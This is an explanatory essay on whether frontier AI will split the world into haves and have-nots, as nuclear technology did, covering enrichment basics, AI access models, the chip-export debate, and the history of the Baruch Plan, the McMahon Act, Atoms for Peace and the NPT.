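# The nuclear analogy for AI access: will frontier AI divide the world into haves and have-nots?

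## What is being compared with what?

The nuclear analogy for artificial intelligence compares advanced AI with nuclear technology. Politicians, researchers and AI executives use it mostly to talk about danger and rivalry between great powers, but also to talk about access. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and some people expect that, similarly, only a small group of states and companies will have frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Whether that expectation is reasonable depends a good deal on how the two technologies work and on which part of the nuclear world a speaker has in mind.

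### Fission, fuel and bombs

Reactors and atomic bombs both run on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus breaks into two large fragments and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, a chain reaction sustains itself. *Nuclear 101*, an introductory tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a reactor releases the energy slowly and turns it into electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once.

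Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb or most reactors, because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, an isotope (a variant of the same element) with three more neutrons, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The most common type of power reactor uses fuel enriched to around 5%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. In the context of weapons, fissile material means highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs.

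The two isotopes are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by a very small difference in mass. The physicist John Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, describes the usual method. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outwards, and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

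If *x*<sub>f</sub>, *x*<sub>p</sub> and *x*<sub>t</sub> are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, then by mass balance each kilogram of product requires (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) / (*x*<sub>f</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) kilograms of feed. With natural uranium as the feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel requires 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, and a kilogram of 93% bomb material requires 232. Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort of enrichment. Reactor fuel needs about 7.3 SWU per kilogram and bomb material about 202.

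Bomb material is much closer to reactor fuel than those last two numbers suggest. A plant that starts from 5% fuel instead of natural uranium needs 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and another 58 SWU to make a kilogram of bomb material. Making the fuel already took about 144 SWU, so 71% of the work was done by the time the uranium was reactor fuel. Most of the work comes early because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, while 5% fuel contains only 19. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that once a country can enrich uranium at all, it is often just months away from weapons-grade uranium.

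The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and a bomb programme needs fewer of them. One large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year, the output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. By Holdren's arithmetic, those centrifuges could instead supply roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could not enrich enough uranium to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr, but even by the lowest estimate its capacity was in theory enough for about six simple bombs a year.

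Reactors also provide a second route to bomb material. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. To obtain it, a state must chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates this separation as easier than enrichment because it sorts different elements rather than isotopes of one element. Holdren considers the technology more demanding than enrichment, more dangerous and harder to conceal. Both can be right, because the chemistry is simpler but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

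By either route, making the material is the hard step. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the shortage of usable material the "main constraining factor" in building nuclear weapons. Assembling the device also takes skill, but Holdren cites estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year once it had the material. The obstacle to making the material is the plant, which most states do not have, rather than the energy. The electricity to enrich uranium for a simple bomb costs $100,000 to $150,000 at American industrial prices.

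A power station without an enrichment or reprocessing plant is a long way from a bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that reactors can run safely without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, and that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries based on this fact. Those countries receive fuel and agree not to enrich. Civil and military use overlap much more in the plants that make and reprocess fuel than in the reactors that burn it. But a country that buys its fuel depends on the seller. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes it away after use, and Holdren lists insurance against a Russian cutoff as one possible reason Iran has its own centrifuges.

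### Training a model and letting others use it

A modern AI model is a large neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. To train the model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on narrower tasks. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

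Running a model after it is trained also takes compute, the computing power that those chips provide. Recent models need more compute than older ones because they write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, but the weights alone are of limited use to a country with nowhere to run them.

Developers decide how much of this to share. They keep some models for internal use only. More often they offer hosted access, running the model on their own computers while customers reach it through an app or through an interface for their own software. The developer can then monitor what customers do, refuse some requests, and end the service. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from full open source, which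 also includes the training data and code. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight in his classification, while customers can use Claude and the main GPT models only through their owners.

Hosted access and published weights differ most in how much control the developer keeps after release. A company can withdraw hosted access immediately, but it cannot recall published weights, because removing the file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. It also cannot make those people install a corrected version.

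Users of open-weight models are roughly three to four months behind users of the best publicly available proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the lag behind the best model in existence is greater.

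Hosted access can also let developers copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires no access to the stronger model beyond its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it requires a stronger model to copy from.

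### Four meanings of "nuclear"

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often have different things in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and concludes that the analogy is "not monolithic". It sorts the works by the problem they address. For the question of access, it is more useful to sort them by what they compare AI with: the bomb, the power station, the controlled material or the treaty system.

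*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The AI version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on each power's ability to attack the others' critical AI infrastructure. As Hatz describes it, this shared vulnerability could deter any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. In that future, a handful of rivals watch each other while other countries are bystanders, and deterrence doesn't depend on whether those countries' citizens can use a good chatbot.

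Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was comparing AI to nuclear power stations when he suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear plants in the United States. In this comparison, AI is a hazardous industry whose operators would have to satisfy a regulator. The public would buy what they produce, as households buy nuclear electricity without owning a reactor. A country could still be left out, but probably because of cost, poor infrastructure or a decision that the risk is not worth it.

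Another part of *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips with nuclear material, proposing to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise compare training with enrichment, since both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could perhaps regulate. They concede that the match is inexact, because chips carry out the process and data is what gets processed. On that reading, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. If this comparison holds, a state's access to frontier AI depends on whether those who control the chips let it buy enough to build its own models.

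António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, drew on the nuclear treaty system when he proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. One such scheme in Hatz's review, "NPT+" by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. Some states would still have frontier AI and others would not, but the division would be agreed and subject to inspection, and the states without it would have a claim to something in return.

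A person can switch between these meanings within a single argument without anyone noticing. That AI might be as dangerous as the bomb is a reason to want to restrict it, but it isn't evidence that AI has an ingredient as easy to guard as enriched uranium, or that states would sign a treaty about it.

### Who goes without, and why

"Haves" and "have-nots" usually refer to states, which suits nuclear weapons because governments own them. AI has more kinds of owners. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A company may therefore refuse access to another company or a private person. It also matters whether those seeking access want to use a model or build one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to follow earlier waves of computing, in which use spread quickly while production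 stayed concentrated. Many people may use frontier models every day in a country that has none of its own.

The reasons for going without a technology also differ. Denial means that someone who has it refuses to provide it. Lack means being without it because of poverty, weak infrastructure or choice. Both can affect states, firms and individuals, as these examples show.

| | Denial | Lack |
|---|---|---|
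| State | A foreign government blocks the sale of advanced chips to it | It has too little electricity for large data centres, or prefers to spend its money elsewhere |
| Firm | A developer closes its account | It cannot raise the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs |
| Individual | A developer offers its best model to selected organisations only | She has no internet connection, or the model handles her language badly |

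Denial and lack can look the same from the outside, but they call for different remedies. Someone who is denied access needs the holder to relent or needs a substitute from elsewhere, while lack calls for money, power lines, skills or a product that fits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two examples of lack. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who have no connection to a hosted model diagnose diseased cassava leaves with one small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla doesn't report that a company had refused to help in either case.

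Some cases don't fit neatly into one column. A very high price looks like lack to the buyer, even though the seller set it. A customer with hosted access to a frontier model today may be denied it tomorrow, much as Iran could run its Bushehr reactor only while Russia supplied the fuel. Downloading an open-weight model removes the dependence on its developer, but the user still has to find the chips to run it.

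## Who argues that AI will divide the world as nuclear weapons did, and how does the argument run?

In June 2023 Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked in *Foreign Policy* who would gain access to AI and who would miss out. His essay, "AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming", opens with two precedents: nuclear weapons, which divided the world into haves and have-nots, and the Industrial Revolution, which let Europe race ahead and set off a wave of colonial expansion.

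Scharre thought that power might concentrate in a few hands, as it did with nuclear weapons, or that AI might spread as smartphones have. AI had spread easily until then, and anyone could find open-source models online. But the new large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, needed so much hardware that only big technology companies could afford to train them. Foreign Policy's editors were more definite, telling subscribers in their introduction to the essay that competition over AI would "create a world of haves and have-nots".

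In his opening, Scharre attributes concentration to cost. A country could fall behind because it can't afford the technology, even if nobody denies it access. Later speakers who used the nuclear comparison were often thinking of countries being denied access.

### Views from countries without a frontier model

Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of the Russian bank and AI developer Sberbank, said in November 2025 that a new "nuclear club" was emerging. He said a country either has its own large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or doesn't. According to Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025), he expected AI to give the leading countries influence on a par with nuclear weapons, and he counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He also said Russia needed at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign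 models", for sensitive uses such as healthcare and online public services.

A national language model is a low bar for such a club, because the model can be well short of the frontier. Russia is a member, yet it lags the United States and China, as Reuters' *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model* noted in June 2026. By then, about six months after the club was announced, Sberbank was marketing "sovereign AI" to countries of the Global South. Vedyakhin conceded that it would at first be slower and less smart than models from Anthropic or DeepSeek, but promised that it would fit the buyers' values. A country that relied on Sberbank's technology would depend on a foreign supplier, which Vedyakhin had told Russia to avoid.

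Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, compared AI with nuclear power at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but he was talking about good and bad uses. The official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), has him saying that the world has seen both nuclear power's destructive force and its positive contributions, and that AI likewise leads to disruption if it is "directionless" and becomes a solution if people guide it well. A New York Times report, reprinted as the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), has him warning of "destruction". The Hindi transcript, in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026), has "disruption", as the official English text does.

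Modi discussed access elsewhere in the speech, without mentioning nuclear power. He said that AI must not be a monopoly, and that while some countries and companies see it as a strategic asset to be developed confidentially, India wants it to be a "Global Common Good" with open and shared code. He was arguing that those who have AI should share it, without predicting whether they will.

Two days before the speech, Harsh Pant of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi made a comparison that focused more on power. In *The Great AI Race*, Pant (2026) writes that AI has become central to strategic competition, much as nuclear technology did during the Cold War. He expects the United States and China to stay dominant while Europe struggles for autonomy and much of the Global South risks marginalisation. This ranking has at least three levels, and countries can move between them. Pant thinks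 India cannot match American or Chinese spending "dollar-for-dollar", but he recommends partnerships to get frontier technology and says the outcome "is not predetermined".

Zeeshan Ahmad's essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, starts with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology with countries that accepted American oversight. (Ahmad dates the speech to April, but Eisenhower gave it in December.) Ahmad argues that the offer created a system in which Washington decided who could have the knowledge and who would lose it for disobedience. Pakistan then faced decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme. He concludes that nuclear expertise "was leased" and could always be taken back.

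Ahmad sees the same arrangement in AI. He points out that the American government banned the export of one Nvidia chip to China and within months allowed it again in return for payment, and that in June 2026 it briefly barred foreigners from two frontier models. A Pakistani university that builds its research on an American model therefore has only a licence, which the government can revoke. In the same way, Iran has Russian reactor fuel but may lose it.

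His essay also describes a competing offer from Xi Jinping, who in July 2026 announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. If two great powers are competing to supply the Global South, a country there may come to depend on one of them, but neither seems eager to shut it out altogether.

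Others forecast a similar division largely without the nuclear comparison. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, responds to the same American restrictions of June 2026. It predicts "a controlled power regime" in which a small group of states and allied companies hold advanced AI and "have-not countries" cannot obtain some capabilities even if they can pay. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries "will never have frontier AI". In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he argues that once frontier AI is a core economic input, its owners will keep pulling further ahead, while everyone else remains a customer or worse.

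Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy make a related case in *The AI Divide* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). According to *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP, other countries can align with the United States or China, try to play one off against the other, or pay for greater independence. These forecasts hardly use the nuclear comparison, so showing that it is poor would do little to refute them.

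### The dispute over selling chips to China

In the best-known nuclear comparison of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on 20 January that shipping advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was speaking at Davos as the United States moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. In an essay the same month, he added that the seller would then be bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings. He was mocking the argument that America wins if other countries run their AI on American hardware.

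In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a huge number of AI systems working together, each more capable than human experts. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had an equivalent, he thinks the others would be about as helpless as mice in a war against humans. Even nuclear weapons might not protect them, because AI might locate their submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. Only comparably powerful AI could defend them. Because each generation of AI can help design the next, the leader's advantage might keep growing.

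Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. He says China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. He therefore argues that refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China would do the most good now.

Amodei argues for refusing to sell to one buyer, China. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to have powerful AI, and he singles out Ukraine and Taiwan as places to defend with it. He worries less about other undemocratic countries with large data centres, because running frontier AI does not enable them to advance it. If his policy succeeded, the main divide would be between a democratic coalition and China, and many countries without frontier models of their own would be on the coalition's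 side as customers.

Jensen Huang disagreed. He was chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, until he resigned on 12 November 2026, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read him a version of Amodei's line, and Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then likened compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which America would not want to send abroad. Huang called that "a lousy analogy".

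Huang's main argument was that China already has what it needs. He said it makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers, and has enough energy to make up for older chips by using more of them. Anthropic had just withheld Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a kind abundant in China. He thought talking with Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for would be safer than treating the country as an enemy.

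Patel replied that, by some estimates, China can produce only a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. More compute would let American companies reach dangerous capabilities first and fix their software before anyone else could attack it. The amount of compute would still matter after that, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand.

Huang and Patel's underlying disagreement was about whether any amount of compute is enough. Huang said in the same interview that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. China can still have plenty only if some fixed amount suffices, and Huang did say that China had passed the threshold for the dangers Patel described. Patel denied that there was a key threshold and said that any additional compute helps. Oddly, this makes AI more like a nuclear weapon on Huang's view than on Patel's.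 A state with enough fissile material for a bomb can build one, even if its rival has a hundred times as much. On Patel's view, having less compute is a disadvantage at every level, which is more like having a smaller economy than like lacking a bomb.

Neither executive was a neutral judge. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Huang rejected the comparison again in May, in a lecture at Stanford. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reports that he also called the export controls a failure that had backfired. (GPUs are the processors that Nvidia sells for AI.)

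### What scholars use the comparison for

Scholars have mostly used the nuclear past to think about governing AI, and less to predict who will have it. Hatz reviewed 43 such works, which she found by searching two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for nuclear terms such as "arms control" combined with "artificial intelligence", and then following up reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. These rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but the resulting sample can't show how widely scholars accept the analogy, because a work that dismissed it in a page or two would probably not have qualified.

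Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, the first of which is the early development of a transformative technology. In that area, Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even if AI teams had security like that of wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, those with the most advanced AI will struggle to keep their lead by secrecy alone.

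The second area, international security and strategy, includes proposals to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that don't take part. Hatz warns that relying on a club of technologically advanced states risks "creating or exacerbating global stratification", an objection also raised against the nuclear regime. Writers in this area largely treat a division into haves and have-nots as a possible downside of policies meant to prevent something worse.

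The third area is international institutions and agreements, including the many proposals for an IAEA for AI. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where writers borrow measures such as risk thresholds, liability rules and incident reporting from nuclear power. A country could adopt all of these measures without changing who has access to AI.

Hatz argues that several uses of the nuclear analogy don't require close similarity, in response to the common objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to help. Theories of deterrence and stability give analysts precise terms, including terms for how the two cases differ. Past failures serve as warnings, and even a nuclear policy that could not work for AI offers a useful lesson. Early plans for international control of atomic energy were also bold, which makes it easier to discuss bold plans for AI.

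This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but not as a basis for predicting who will have access. The argument that few countries will have frontier AI because few have nuclear weapons works only if AI shares whatever kept nuclear weapons scarce. A difference between the two technologies may therefore undermine the prediction even if the analogy is still useful as a warning.

### The argument in four premises

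Of the people quoted above, Amodei comes closest to giving the whole argument. Assembled from its various versions, it has four premises:

1. Frontier AI is decisive: a state that has it gains so much military or economic power that a state without it cannot compete.
2. Its holders can control it, either by guarding the inputs, chips above all, or by deciding who may use the finished models. In economists' terms, it is excludable.
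3. The holders have reason to withhold it.
4. Those without it can neither catch up nor find an adequate substitute.

If all four premises are true, a few states and companies will have the strongest systems, and everyone else will be shut out and much weaker as a result. The authors differ in which premises they rely on and in what they expect to happen.

| Author | Premises the author relies on most | Expected division |
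|---|---|---|
| Scharre, in Foreign Policy | AI is decisive; the cost of hardware may keep others from catching up | Undecided: a few holders, or wide spread |
| Vedyakhin, in Reuters | AI is decisive; retrained foreign models are no substitute in sensitive uses | Countries with a national model and countries without one |
| Pant | AI is decisive; most countries cannot match the leaders' spending | Two dominant powers, a struggling Europe, a Global South at risk |
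| Ahmad | Washington can control chips and models, and gains leverage by doing so | Owners and tenants |
| TRT World | All four, with control over the use of models as the new element | Access according to alliance |
| Amodei | All four, applied to China | A democratic coalition and its autocratic rivals |
| Leicht | AI is decisive; its owners pull further ahead | Owners and customers |

Modi doesn't fit any of these rows because he used nuclear power to illustrate a choice between good and bad uses. Huang disputes both the second and fourth premises because he thinks China can reach the frontier whether or not America sells it chips.

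The other three premises are enough to establish exclusion, but exclusion divides the world in a way that matters only if AI is also decisive. A library with the only copy of a manuscript can lock it away, may have reason to, and would leave scholars with no substitute, but no government would worry about it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute accepts that sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, might be overwhelming, but argues that the effect would probably be less sudden than Hiroshima. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it.

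It may also be hard to tell who has developed superintelligence. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence.

As AI becomes more powerful, its holders have more reason to withhold it, but everyone else has more reason to steal it, copy it or spend heavily on building their own. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project because the bomb was so valuable. Greater power therefore does not simply strengthen the argument that AI will divide the world.

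The premise that holders will withhold AI doesn't specify which countries they will refuse. Amodei would refuse China because it is an autocracy, a rival and second only to the United States in AI. None of this is a reason to refuse Kenya or Portugal. For most of the world to go without, holders would need a reason to turn away willing buyers that are neither rivals nor threats. Every holder would also have to refuse, because any one of them could give other countries access by selling it or publishing its model's weights. Ahmad's argument doesn't require such widespread refusal. On his account, Washington can supply almost everyone, so long as it keeps the power to stop. This weaker premise supports only the weaker conclusion that other countries will be dependent rather than excluded.

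Whether AI divides the world also depends heavily on how long it takes to catch up. If AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei fears, the leader might get permanently out of reach in the few months by which open-weight models trail. If it doesn't, it is hard to call countries have-nots when they use roughly what the leaders were using a few months earlier.

Finally, AI could divide the world even if no one withholds access to it. If frontier models cost more than most countries can afford, as Scharre's opening and Pant's essay suggest, the argument doesn't need its second and third premises. Evidence that chips are harder to guard than uranium would weaken Amodei's case for export controls, but not this version of the argument. This version would be weaker if training became cheaper, good free models were available, or several countries formed a partnership to share the cost.

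## How did nuclear technology divide states into two classes?

The legal division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not dates from 1968, when the NPT opened for signature. The American government had first proposed, in 1946, that no country should own the means of making a bomb. When that failed, it relied on secrecy, even towards its closest ally, and from 1953 it offered civil technology to countries that promised not to build weapons.

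### The Baruch Plan

Between July 1944 and June 1946, scientists and officials drew up at least seven schemes for the international control of atomic energy (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The boldest came in March 1946 from an American panel chaired by David Lilienthal, whose leading technical mind was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee the plants that could make bomb material, look for hidden ones, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that Oppenheimer did not believe control could rest on secrecy. But making a bomb took uranium as well as knowledge, and experts then thought uranium was rare.

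President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he proposed that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then work out how to check that everyone had obeyed. He also refused to give up the veto.

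Each side was asking the other to go first. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets wanted the United States to scrap its bombs with no way of knowing whether Moscow was building some. On 31 December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

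The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, attributes much of the failure to Moscow's refusal to give up its veto or accept outside interference. Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, complicate this account slightly. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for its silence on international control, and Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center commentary doubts that either man thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and he wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its nuclear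 monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

If Gromyko was right, a concession on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. But the Americans never tested this, because they considered no concessions on the plan as a whole. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

### Britain shut out

Britain authorised work on an atomic bomb in 1941 and merged its effort into the Manhattan Project in 1943. In a memorandum of 16 November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Nine months later, Truman signed a law that prevented such cooperation.

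The bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, originally held out some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries, according to a history by Andrew Brown published by Harvard's Belfer Center. By the time it became law, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, could carry the death penalty. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) provides for sharing industrial knowledge, but only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use for destruction. The Baruch Plan was the only serious proposal for such safeguards, so its failure left Britain waiting for safeguards that nobody was about to establish.

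In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The UK government's own account presents the decision as a result of the American act, but that cannot be the whole reason, because British officials were making contingency plans to produce plutonium as early as September 1945, when the partnership still seemed alive. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued in 1946 that Britain needed the bomb so that its ministers would not be lectured by American ones. The act made the British bomb more expensive and probably delayed it, but British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of what they had learned there.

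Nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain resumed in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Under that year's Mutual Defence Agreement, the two countries began to exchange weapon designs again. Congress had changed the law to allow this, but only for allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. An ally that needed help to build its first bomb still could not get it.

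### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years before Britain did. Secrecy had failed to preserve the American monopoly, and it also kept US reactor technology from friendly countries that wanted electricity or research reactors. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an alternative, known as Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations General Assembly. The United States would share civil nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to make weapons. A new international agency would hold uranium contributed by the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful uses.

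The IAEA was founded in 1957 as a much weaker body than the one Lilienthal's panel had imagined. National governments and companies keep their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks what they do with it. It does not own the world's mines or run its dangerous plants, and Summerscales notes that by 1957 prospectors had found too much uranium for anyone to control the ore. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. They try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. If they cannot account for the material, the agency's Board of Governors can report the country to the Security Council, where any permanent member can still block action with the veto that Baruch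 wanted to remove.

Atoms for Peace spread civil nuclear technology widely, and some recipients later built weapons, which their suppliers had not intended. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as examples. The NPT legitimised only France's programme, not all three as Summerscales claims, because India and Pakistan tested too late to qualify as nuclear-weapon states and have never joined the treaty.

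### What each side promised in the NPT

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together. Their August 1967 draft contained no article on disarmament, and the states without nuclear weapons insisted on adding one. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

Article IX(3) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the cut-off date, so no other state can qualify. A country that builds a bomb later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and would have to disarm first.

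| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I | Will not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Will not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept inspections at home | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
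| III(2) | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Same duty |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy; duty to help others to share in it | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of technology |
| VI | Pursue negotiations in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | Same duty, though they have no nuclear weapons to give up |

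Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and opened their civil nuclear industries to inspection. In return they got the same commitments from each other, a claim to civil nuclear technology, and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would negotiate towards disarmament. The five gave up the freedom to supply nuclear weapons to their allies, but kept their own in the meantime. The nuclear partnership between the United States and Britain remained largely intact, because Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states build a bomb but not from helping each other improve their designs.

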